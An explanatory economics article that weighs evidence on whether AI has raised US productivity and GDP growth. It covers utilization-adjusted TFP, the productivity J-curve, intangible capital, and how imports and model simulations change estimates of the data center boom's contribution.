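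According to Fernald, firms in a downturn keep skilled employees they expect to need later, even with too little for them to do. They also cut night shifts, which cost extra, and shut factories whose output wouldn't cover wages and materials. In each case measured inputs fall by less than output.

Nobody records effort, and few firms report how long their machines run. Fernald, working with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball, developed a way to infer changes in both from hours per worker, which statisticians do record. A firm that needs more output quickly will at the same time keep its staff longer, ask them to work harder and run its machines for more of the week. So when hours per worker rise, effort and machine time have probably risen too.

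The economists use annual data to estimate, for each industry, how much output rises beyond what measured inputs explain when hours per worker rise 1 percent. To avoid confusing busy periods with better technology, they use only changes in output that came from shifts in demand. Fernald then filters slow trends out of quarterly hours per worker, keeping only swings that last up to eight years. He multiplies these swings by the industry estimates and averages across industries to get a quarterly utilization series, which he subtracts from TFP growth.

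If the estimate for an industry were 1.5 and its hours per worker rose 0.4 percent, utilization would rise 0.6 percent. If the industry's TFP grew 1.0 percent, its utilization-adjusted TFP would then grow 0.4 percent.

The filter is least reliable for the most recent quarters because it normally uses data from before and after a movement to separate swings from trends. Fernald's method can also miss changes in the use of equipment that needs few workers. Because servers can run day and night without anyone working longer, a cluster of AI chips may go from half empty to full without changing hours per worker. The method would then leave the gain in adjusted TFP.

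### What the accounts show since 2023

Luck's CSIS analysis used the San Francisco Fed's current version of Fernald's series. Over the four quarters to early 2026, utilization-adjusted TFP grew 0.07 percent, while labor productivity rose about 2.5 percent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that almost none of that year's productivity growth came from better technology.

The San Francisco Fed updated the series in August 2026, and the new figures are weaker still. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, labor productivity grew 2.0 percent on average. Utilization contributed 1.5 percentage points, capital per hour and labor quality together contributed 0.9, and adjusted TFP fell 0.4 percent. The annualized quarterly rates varied widely.

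| Percent, annual rate | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Utilization | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Taken literally, the last two columns mean that American business technology got worse at an annual rate of 2 percent in the first half of 2026. That is hard to believe when AI systems were improving quickly and more firms were using them. More likely, the method overestimated utilization or the output data missed something. The update also predates the figures for the third quarter of 2026, when labor productivity grew at a rate of 4.9 percent. A single year of this series is therefore weak evidence, whether the number is 0.07 or −0.4.

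Averages over several years are more informative. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses the same data to compare the period since early 2023 with two earlier periods.

| Percent a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Since 2023, capital investment and utilization have contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022. Growth in output per hour has risen by one point, and adjusted TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. If AI had so far mainly made the same people and equipment more productive, adjusted TFP should have contributed more, unless something else was holding it down.

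Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* reports a similar finding by Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. He found that total factor productivity had changed little and that companies were getting more from capital they already had. For example, they were running existing factories longer, filling more hotel rooms and making greater use of server racks and AI chips they had already bought.

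Tedeschi's last example shows that AI can itself raise utilization. If demand for chatbots fills data centers that had been half empty, AI caused the increase. The accounts still put it under utilization, just as they would a rise in hotel occupancy that has nothing to do with AI.

Gains from utilization are also limited, because a hotel can't fill more rooms than it has and a chip can't run more than 24 hours a day. If higher utilization explains much of the pickup, output per hour may stay at its new level, but its growth should slow once firms have little spare capacity left.

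### Fewer hours or more output

Luck's main argument doesn't depend on Fernald's adjustment. Luck compares the years since 2022 with 2013–2019 and finds that growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 points a year through 2025, while output growth barely changed. The slowdown in labor is large enough to account for the whole pickup in TFP and leaves a technology residual slightly below zero. Luck concludes that firms mostly let go of surplus workers.

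Growth accounting alone can't show whether AI caused a rise in TFP. The formula subtracts labor's contribution from output growth, so when firms produce the same output with fewer hours, TFP rises whatever the reason. With labor's weight at about 0.6, a 1.3-point slowdown in hours growth adds roughly 0.8 points to TFP growth if output and capital grow as before. The calculation is the same whether firms laid off idle staff or used AI to do some of the staff's work.

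Luck acknowledges that new technology could have reduced the need for labor but doubts it, because growth in capital input also fell. Firms replacing people with machines would normally be buying more machines, unless they were investing heavily in intangible capital that the statistics miss. Luck also has evidence that the industries with the most surplus labor cut back the most.

Luck also compares the present with earlier periods and thinks it looks more like 2009 than the boom of 1995–2000. In that boom, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, productivity jumped because hours fell faster than output. The present also differs from 1987–1995, before the computer boom, when personal computers were spreading but hours were still rising.

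Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, found that since the mid-1980s labor productivity has tended to rise when hours are weak, whereas it used to rise and fall with the economy. Strong productivity alongside slow hiring is therefore common in recent business cycles, with or without a new technology.

But the finding that output growth barely changed depends on comparing recent growth with 2013–2019, when the economy was expanding throughout. Output growth did rise relative to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for the whole business cycle, which include the financial crisis.

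| Percent a year | Output | Hours | Capital input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

Output has grown 0.6 percentage points faster since 2019 than it did in 2007–2019, while growth in hours has slowed by only 0.1 points. Capital has grown slightly faster. Even in 2024 and 2025, when hours were weak, faster output accounts for about 0.7 points of the 1.1-point rise in productivity growth. In the BEA account, labor's contribution rose after 2021, the reverse of Luck's result, but the comparison starts in 1997 and so includes two recessions and the pandemic. Growth accounting therefore involves the problem of choosing a baseline for each input.

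Labor market data also don't fit well with mass layoffs of surplus workers, which should have raised unemployment. Li notes that unemployment has stayed close to 4.1 percent since late 2024 even as job growth has declined, which suggests that the supply of workers and employers' demand for them slowed together. A shrinking supply of workers would raise capital per hour even without AI or layoffs of surplus staff.

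The utilization-adjusted figure, which Luck presents as an independent check on the hours argument, partly overlaps with it. Fernald's adjustment is partly meant to capture surplus staff with little to do, since their effort per hour is low. When the firm lets them go, effort per remaining hour rises, and so does utilization. The agreement between the two results is reassuring, but they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

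### How economists traced the 1990s boom to computers

Economists have used growth accounting to answer a similar question about computers. About 13 years passed between Solow's remark that computers were missing from the productivity statistics and a consensus on what they had contributed, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel and, separately, Jorgenson and colleagues did much of the work that settled the question around 2000.

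They looked for information technology's contribution in both the capital term and the residual. For the capital term, they estimated rents for information technology assets, as in the AI example above, to calculate how much firms' use of the technology had added to growth. For the residual, they looked at the industries that made computers and chips, where TFP was rising fast because each year they produced far better products from roughly the same inputs. Multiplying an industry's TFP growth by its sales as a share of GDP gives its contribution to national TFP growth.

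A small industry can contribute a large share of TFP growth. In the BEA account, makers of computers and electronics produced only about 1.5 percent of the economy's value added but supplied over a quarter of TFP growth from 1997 to 2024.

According to Highfill and Samuels, the consensus was that producing information technology was the dominant source of TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. Producing the technology and investing in it together accounted for over a quarter of economic growth. There was little sign of spillovers, meaning gains to users beyond what they paid for the equipment. The economist Kevin Stiroh found in 2002 that industries that invested in information technology had faster growth in labor productivity but not in TFP.

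This history is a reason to take the current figures seriously, but it also makes it harder to draw conclusions about AI from them. If AI follows the same course, the firms that use it may show mostly capital deepening, and TFP growth may be concentrated in the companies that make chips and AI models. The San Francisco Fed notes that labor productivity also began to grow faster than adjusted TFP around mid-1996, early in the computer boom.

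Growth accountants in the 1990s also had better data on computers than economists now have on AI. In 1996 BEA adopted a way of measuring output that gave proper weight to the shift toward computers, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded its use of quality-adjusted prices and added measures of the services that information technology capital provides. Economists could find computers in the data because statisticians had given them a category. AI doesn't have one yet, and much of it is hard to count because it is free or bundled into other products.

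Cloud computing also makes it harder to trace capital to the firms that use it. If a bank buys servers, they count as its capital. If it rents the same computing power from a cloud provider, Bontadini and colleagues point out, the payment counts as a running cost. The servers still appear in the national total, but as the provider's capital.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

Growth accounting divides up the growth that happened. Even with a perfect AI term, it wouldn't estimate how much growth there would have been without AI, which attribution requires.

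In the made-up economy, AI capital contributed 0.4 points to growth. If investors without AI would have spent the same money on warehouses and delivery vans, adding 0.3 points, then AI's effect through investment would be only 0.1 points. If AI instead displaced no other investment and led utilities to build power plants and companies to buy faster networks, adding 0.2 points under "other capital", its effect would be 0.6 points. The accounts alone would not show which case was true.

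Both of these responses are plausible today. Carollo and colleagues report that data center construction has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, which makes other firms' equipment more expensive. In the BEA table, the contribution of other capital fell from 0.57 points before 2021 to 0.31 afterward, which is consistent with crowding out. But BEA traces the slowdown in capital mainly to finance, real estate and leasing, and it began before the biggest AI spending, so AI may not have caused it.

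A related problem makes growth accounting understate new technology even when nothing goes wrong with the data. When technology improves, equipment becomes more profitable, so firms buy more of it. In the long run capital tends to grow as fast as output, which means that capital per hour grows at the same rate as output per hour. Ignoring labor quality and utilization, the formula becomes

growth of Y/H = s × growth of Y/H + growth of A

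and therefore

growth of Y/H = growth of A ÷ (1 − s)

With a capital share s of 0.4, a technology that adds 0.6 points to TFP growth eventually adds 1.0 point to labor productivity growth. The other 0.4 points appear in the accounts as capital deepening, and much of that may be investment in ordinary buildings and vehicles. An estimate that counted only AI equipment and the residual would miss that investment. This effect takes years to build up, so it probably matters less for the past three years than it will for the next ten.

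The residual, by contrast, includes too much. Fernald warns that it captures any errors that arise when the formula's assumptions fail. For example, if firms can charge well above cost, income shares no longer measure how much each input adds to output. The residual also rises when workers move to more productive firms, even if no firm improves its technology. It includes the effects of better vaccines, new drilling methods and remote work as well.

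Errors in the weights also affect measured TFP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labor's share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The TFP accounts define total cost differently, leaving out most taxes on production, and labor's weight there is closer to 60 percent. If capital's weight rose from 0.40 to 0.47, with capital per hour growing 2.3 percent and labor quality 0.6 percent as in 2025, measured TFP growth would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, half of the speedup in TFP that Li finds.

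Revisions can cause similar problems. The first estimate of TFP growth in 2024 for the private business sector was 1.3 percent. The Bureau's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised it to 1.5 percent, and the Bureau's March 2026 release put it at 1.6 percent. Revising one year's growth by 0.3 percentage points changes the average since early 2023 by nearly 0.1 points.

The residual also includes the effect of any AI use that statisticians fail to record as an input. BEA notes that a company may be using AI inside software it already pays for, so faster TFP growth in an industry could be a sign of unrecorded AI use. But the residual can also be too low, because when a firm pays its own staff to reorganize work around AI, statisticians count the hours as input immediately but mostly don't count the resulting new way of working as output.

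## Unmeasured investment and the productivity J-curve

When official output leaves out a firm's work on reorganizing around AI, measured productivity falls even if the reorganization is going well. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures understate productivity growth in the early years of a general-purpose technology and overstate it once the early investments pay off. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true path and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

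### Missing output, then a missing input

In the Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson explains the dip by comparing two uses of the same employees. If they put up an office building, statisticians count the building as investment, which is part of output. If they spend the year redesigning the company to use AI, statisticians count their hours but record no output. Both projects create something of lasting value, but the redesign lowers measured output per hour.

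The overstatement begins once the new organization is in use. It helps produce goods, as the building does, but statisticians don't count it as capital. They subtract the building's contribution from output growth but leave the new organization's in the residual, where it looks like better technology.

In the strict sense, the J-curve concerns growth that has already happened but that the statistics miss. People also use the term for any new technology that pays off slowly, which is a different problem. For example, Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a slide presentation of the same research, notes that more than half of US manufacturing plants had no electricity in 1919, 30 years after engineers standardized alternating-current systems. Those plants really were less productive than they could have been.

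### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose the chair maker has a fixed number of staff and machines, and small improvements unrelated to AI raise its true TFP by 1 percent a year. For three years it spends 2 percent of its output on redesigning work for AI by taking staff off chair production, and then those staff go back to making chairs. Each dollar of redesign adds 20 cents a year to later output, so each year's redesign raises output by 0.4 percent from the following year on. For simplicity, the redesign never wears out and growth rates add up.

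| Year | Staff leaving or rejoining chair production | Gain from earlier redesign | True TFP growth | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After three years, measured TFP has risen 1.8 percent, while true TFP has risen 3 percent. After five years, measured TFP has risen 6.2 percent, while true TFP has risen 5 percent. The extra 1.2 percentage points are the return on the redesign, which would be credited to capital if the accounts were complete.

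The error in the level of labor productivity disappears once the redesign ends, while the error in TFP lasts as long as the new way of working does. Because staff and machines stay the same, measured output per hour grows at the rates in the last column, which add up to 6.2. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, output per hour would grow by 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.0 percent, for the same total.

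Staff returning to making chairs accounts for 2 percentage points of the 3.4 percent growth in year 4. A burst of growth after a reorganization can therefore overstate how much the reorganization achieved.

### The correction formula

For a whole economy, let η be unrecorded intangible investment as a share of true output, meaning recorded and unrecorded output together. Syverson gives the correction as

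true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)

Intangible investment appears with a plus sign because it is unmeasured output, and capital appears with a minus sign because it stands in for the unmeasured input. The formula assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as recorded capital, and that statisticians treat all non-labor income as income from recorded capital. It suits an economy that already has plenty of both kinds of capital, but not the chair maker, whose intangible capital grows from nothing while its machines stay the same.

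Suppose η is 2 percent, measured TFP grows 0.7 percent a year and capital grows 3 percent.

| Growth of unrecorded investment, percent | True TFP growth, percent | Error in measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.5 too low |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 too low |
| 3 | 0.7 | almost none |
| −20 | 0.2 | 0.5 too high |

The error in measured TFP growth depends mainly on how fast unrecorded investment grows relative to capital. A country could put a tenth of its output into unrecorded assets every year, and its measured TFP growth would still be nearly right if that investment grew at the same rate as capital.

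### Sizes for earlier technologies

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated η from stock prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than a dollar when it acquires a dollar's worth of some asset, investors presumably believe the firm has also gained other valuable assets, such as trained staff and better processes.

For research and development, Syverson reports a market value of about $2 for every dollar spent, which implies about a dollar of unrecorded assets. But the correction to TFP is small because research spending has been stable for decades and so has grown about as fast as capital.

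The corrections for computers are larger. An earlier study had found that each dollar of hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4, and the three economists used a round $10. On that assumption, true TFP in 2016 was 3.7 percent above the official level because of intangibles tied to hardware, and 12.4 percent above it because of those tied to software. In the published paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the combined correction at 15.9 percent by the end of 2017.

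The hardware error built up over almost 50 years. If the software error took about as long, the two together averaged only about 0.3 points of growth a year. According to Syverson, official figures had recently been overstating growth because of hardware, as the second half of the J-curve implies. He found software's position on the curve less clear. The corrections also don't explain the productivity slowdown after 2004, and they make the slowdown through 2018 slightly larger.

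All of these estimated sizes depend on the $10 ratio. The range within two standard errors of $12 is $4 to $20, and the economists also ran their calculations with ratios as low as $2. A firm's stock market value can also exceed the cost of its assets because the firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic. Both are serious concerns when applying the method to AI companies during an investment boom.

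Syverson made a rough calculation for AI in Australia, where businesses invested an estimated $1.9 billion in AI in 2022. If each dollar came with $5 of unrecorded investment, true GDP was about 0.4 percent higher than reported. The effect on growth is smaller. With AI investment growing at the expected 24 percent a year and capital at perhaps 3 percent, the formula gives less than 0.1 percentage points of missing growth.

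### Whether the payoff began in 2025

In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, Brynjolfsson argued that new data suggested the United States was leaving the dip and "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The main evidence was the estimate of 2.7 percent productivity growth in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

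That estimate drew on a revision to the jobs data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first reported that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, then cut the figure to 181,000. Brynjolfsson reasoned that because GDP had stayed strong, growing 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, fewer workers must have produced about the same output (Carrigan, 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, a blog post that quotes the article).

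The jobs revision was too small to account for much of the claimed 1.3-point acceleration. It removed 403,000 jobs from US payrolls of roughly 160 million, or about 0.25 percent. That would add at most a quarter of a point to growth in output per worker during 2025.

The 3.7 percent output figure was a forecast. On February 20 the government put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 1.4 percent, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, which attributes the low figure partly to a government shutdown. The 2.3-point shortfall in the annual rate leaves GDP about 0.6 percent lower at the end of the year than forecast, more than twice the effect of the jobs revision.

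The Economist used GDP and total hours to estimate productivity growth of about 1.9 percent in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. It also listed reasons why output per worker might have risen without AI. Tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction, which raises the average even if no individual worker becomes more productive. A sharp fall in temporary jobs had a similar effect. Output growth had also outpaced job growth by at least 2 percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

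Official figures followed in March.

| Estimate for 2025 | Annual average growth, percent | Fourth quarter on fourth quarter, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, February | 2.7 | |
| The Economist, February | 1.9 | |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, March 5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, March 24 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first pair of official figures, and Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported the second. The annual average ended up closer to The Economist's estimate. Brynjolfsson's number better matches growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but the revision lowered that measure too. The Bureau has since incorporated the 2026 annual update of the national accounts, so the March figures are not final.

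Growth of 2.1 percent is well above the 1.4 percent that Brynjolfsson used for the past decade. But according to the exchange operator CME Group, productivity grew 2.0 percent in 2023 and 3.0 percent in 2024, so growth slowed in the year when the payoff supposedly began.

Later data slightly support the argument. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, though one strong quarter accounted for about half of that growth.

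### Measuring AI as intangible capital

Economists can try to measure missing assets directly instead of inferring them from stock prices. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) treats AI as a kind of software. It counts software research and development as part of software capital, because that is where the cost of training AI models mostly appears.

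Software's contribution to productivity growth is the sum of two parts. The first is total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the industries that make software, weighted by those industries' share of the economy. The second is capital deepening across all industries as firms use more software per hour of work.

| Nonfarm business sector, a year | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth, percent | 0.8 | 2.0 |
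| Contribution of making and using software, points | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In the later period, the use of software contributed 0.67 points to productivity growth and its production contributed 0.37. Together they account for half of that growth and half of its 1.2-point acceleration. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI has already had a significant effect.

It is safer to read these figures as a ceiling on AI's contribution through software. They include payroll systems, video games and all other software, and most of the later period came before ChatGPT. The starting years were also unusually weak. Bontadini and colleagues say that a definitive answer needs further research.

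Their method mostly does not cover the J-curve's missing assets, because official statistics already count software and research as investment. Data are a better example of a missing asset. The national accounts leave out purchases of data, for instance. The same team estimates from a survey of around 400 British firms that investment in data is about 10 percent of business value added, compared with about 4 percent for software.

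Investment in data is large, but omitting it may not distort measured TFP growth much. Under the correction formula, the omission would barely change TFP growth if data investment grew as fast as other capital. If it grew 10 percentage points faster each year, measured TFP growth would be about 0.9 points too low. The error would be smaller in practice because some data spending overlaps with assets that economists already measure. New international accounting rules will treat data as an asset, but statistical agencies are years from applying them.

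Highfill and Samuels, at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, looked for AI's effects indirectly, by comparing industries, because the accounts have no figures on how much firms spend on AI or how its quality has changed. They point out that firms using AI don't necessarily need the large capital investments that computers required. If AI users invest mainly in training and reorganization, economists will have fewer purchases to trace than they did in the computer boom.

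Even surveys of which companies use AI are unreliable. Highfill and Samuels report that the share of companies that didn't know whether they used AI in production rose from 6.7 percent in 2018 to 24.6 percent in 2022. They recommend more industry detail, the same questions every year, and definitions that separate making AI from using it. These changes would help, but they wouldn't measure how much firms spend on redesigning work.

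### What would count against it

The J-curve is consistent with both weak productivity data, if the economy is in the dip, and strong data, if the payoff has started. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote of a J-curve for AI, "Maybe there is", then "Maybe not." In the Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson writes that persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect, and that measured growth can understate actual growth for well over a decade. This is correct, but it means national productivity figures alone can't refute the J-curve for a long time.

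Evidence on spending could show whether unrecorded AI investment is hiding productivity growth. Suppose this investment is growing 30 percentage points a year faster than capital. To hide one point of TFP growth, it would have to equal about 3.4 percent of output. If it all came from staff time, it would take nearly an hour and a half of every worker's 40-hour week, including workers whose jobs have little to do with AI. A survey that found much less time going into training and redesign would rule out a dip of that size.

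Survey evidence so far points to less unrecorded investment. The Economist cites a study in which executives spent only about 1.5 hours a week using AI, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. It concludes that the reorganization of firms has barely begun. If so, unrecorded investment is probably too small to hide much growth, and firms have little to gain from it yet.

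A payoff also has to be in proportion to earlier spending. At the chair maker's return of 20 cents on the dollar, raising output by 1.3 percent in one year would require earlier redesign work worth 6.5 percent of a year's output. Spending on that scale before 2025 seems unlikely, because only about 5 percent of companies used AI to produce goods or services in 2022, according to Highfill and Samuels. Returns could have been far higher than 20 percent, but then AI would be raising true productivity, and the case for AI's contribution would no longer depend on unmeasured investment.

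Under the J-curve, the same firms should also go through both the early dip and the later gains. Some studies find early losses among firms that adopt AI, which fits the dip. If the later gains went mostly to firms that had never reorganized, something other than the J-curve would have to explain them.

TFP provides a more immediate test of the claim about 2025. Returns on unrecorded assets go into the residual, so a payoff should raise measured TFP growth. But official TFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, and utilization-adjusted TFP declined slightly over the year to mid-2026. Both results count against a payoff that began in 2025, unless something else was lowering TFP.

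## Counting the data center boom: GDP shares, imports and model simulations

Official statistics capture the money firms spend on data centers much better than the time they spend redesigning work. Spending on chips, servers and software grew so fast in 2025 that one economist credited it with 92 percent of US growth in the first half of the year. Others put AI's share of the year's growth near zero. They used much the same government data but different methods. Some added up AI-related spending, others subtracted imported equipment, and a few tried to estimate how large the economy would be without the boom.

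### Adding up the spending

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of GDP in early 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that investment in this category grew at annual rates of 36 percent in the first quarter and 20 percent in the second. Average growth of 28 percent in a category that makes up 4 percent of GDP adds about 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth.

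Harvard economist Jason Furman did a calculation of this kind in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. He found that the category supplied 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and that the rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent.

The share was high partly because total growth was low. An estimate from the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, relayed by the blog Noahpinion, implied growth of about 1.2 percent a year for that half, and a contribution of 1.1 points is 92 percent of that. Later data put growth at −0.6 percent in the first quarter and 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent, which lowers the share to 69 percent. Analysts at Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, got 70 percent. A share of growth has no meaning for the first quarter alone, because GDP shrank. In the third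 quarter, GDP grew 4.3 percent while the category grew only 5 percent, so the same arithmetic gives AI about a twentieth of growth.

Estimates also depend on which spending counts as AI. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, considers information processing too broad a measure. Software accounted for most of the category's growth in the second quarter of 2025, and software spending was rising quickly long before chatbots. Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*, an investment firm's tally, reports software growth of 14 percent in 2025, compared with 9 percent a year from 2010 to 2024. It still counts all of the 2025 growth as AI-related, and so attributes 0.8 percentage points of the year's 2.2 percent GDP growth, or 36 percent, to hardware and software.

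Rubinton and Patro (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed, used a broader measure in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, with data through the third quarter of 2025. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, lists its four categories as information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. Gizmodo reports the St. Louis Fed result as 39 percent of GDP growth.

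### Subtracting the imports

GDP measures what a country produces. To calculate it, statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. They subtract imports only because the other items already include them. That is why the chair maker's imported server left GDP unchanged. AI imports don't reduce growth through this subtraction, although news reports often describe them as a drag on it.

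Counting the investment but not the imports therefore overstates AI's contribution by a lot. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and many of the finished servers arrive from Mexico and Vietnam. Research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, as reported by Axios, found that AI-related products rose from 15 percent of US imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025. In April, Fortune (2026) reported from the same research that imports of these products had grown 73 percent since 2023, while all other imports had grown 3 percent.

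Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from technology investment for each quarter of 2025 then available. This cut the first-quarter contribution from more than 1 point to about 0.3 points.

| Contribution to GDP growth, points | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investment, net of imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GDP growth, percent | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

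They put technology's average share of growth at around 20 percent, but the rounded figures in the table imply a share closer to 15 percent. Either way, consumer spending contributed more than technology investment in every quarter.

Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, gave a lower estimate, saying that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. According to Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, the bank's economists argued that imports had offset the investment entirely. Morningstar's analysts think that view is incomplete.

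| Estimate | Period | Imports | AI's share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 post | First half of 2025 | Not subtracted | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | Not subtracted | 70% |
| Carson Group | All of 2025 | Not subtracted | 36% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Subtracted | About 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | All of 2025 | Subtracted | About zero |

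Subtracting imports can understate GDP if the accounts miss related exports. Suppose a server is imported for $100, of which $50 pays for an American firm's chip design. Imports rise by $100, and the accounts should also record $50 of exported design services. If they miss the $50, they understate GDP by that amount. Carpinelli and colleagues name this as a possible source of error, along with the chance that statisticians record some servers as running costs instead of investment. In September, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Goldman's economists that AI had added about $160 billion to "true" GDP since 2022, but only $45 billion to measured GDP. Even the larger figure is only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

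Matching imports to AI is also guesswork, because the trade data don't show whether an imported computer went to a data center or a household. Soto and colleagues handle this by scaling down computer imports in proportion to capital goods' share of combined capital and consumer goods imports. Their net estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was about five times the previous quarter's and about a third of GDP growth, so even careful accounting can produce a large estimate in some quarters. When GDP grew 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) again found very large AI investment and a much smaller net contribution.

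### The economy without the boom

An opinion piece published by the IMF says that "Stripped of AI, GDP would have been markedly weaker." This holds only if no other growth would have replaced AI's contribution. Furman made the same point in 2025 about the 92 percent figure. In October, Fortune (2025) quoted his view that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI added.

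A year later, Furman (2026) replaced that rough guess with a simulation in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He used FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations describe households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. An economist can run the model with and without an event and take the difference as the estimated effect.

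Furman defined the data center boom as spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction above its 2015–2022 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that 75 percent of it went to imports, with import shares of close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and about 10 percent for construction.

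| Simulation | GDP, percent | Unemployment rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Buildout and stock market gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Buildout alone, steady at 1.6 percent of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Buildout alone, growing by another 0.5 percent of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7 | −0.35 |

These are differences in the level of GDP. Spread over the two and a quarter years since mid-2024, the gain of 0.3 percent adds a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and the gain of 0.6 percent adds a little under 0.3. With GDP growing at a bit over 2 percent a year, AI would account for roughly 5 to 15 percent of growth.

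Two assumptions lower Furman's estimates. First, he assumes the Fed follows the model's standard rule and gradually raises interest rates when output exceeds the economy's capacity or inflation picks up. Higher rates reduce housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. The rule matters a good deal here because the Fed already considered the economy to be at full employment, with inflation above target. Second, he assumes that people form expectations from past patterns in the data. If households instead saw what AI could do and expected to be richer in ten years, they would probably spend more today, and the boost to demand would be larger.

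The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, including those from the new data centers. Furman thinks such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs debatable. Because the simulation treats the boom only as a burst of spending (a demand shock), its results don't show whether AI has made work more productive.

Including the effect of rising share prices on spending doubles the estimate, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Higher share prices make shareholders richer, and they spend some of the gain. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes this wealth effect as one of two ways AI supports demand, alongside investment. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. But the 0.6 percent figure is weaker than the 0.3 because it also requires estimating what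 share prices would have been without AI, which is no easier to observe than GDP without AI.

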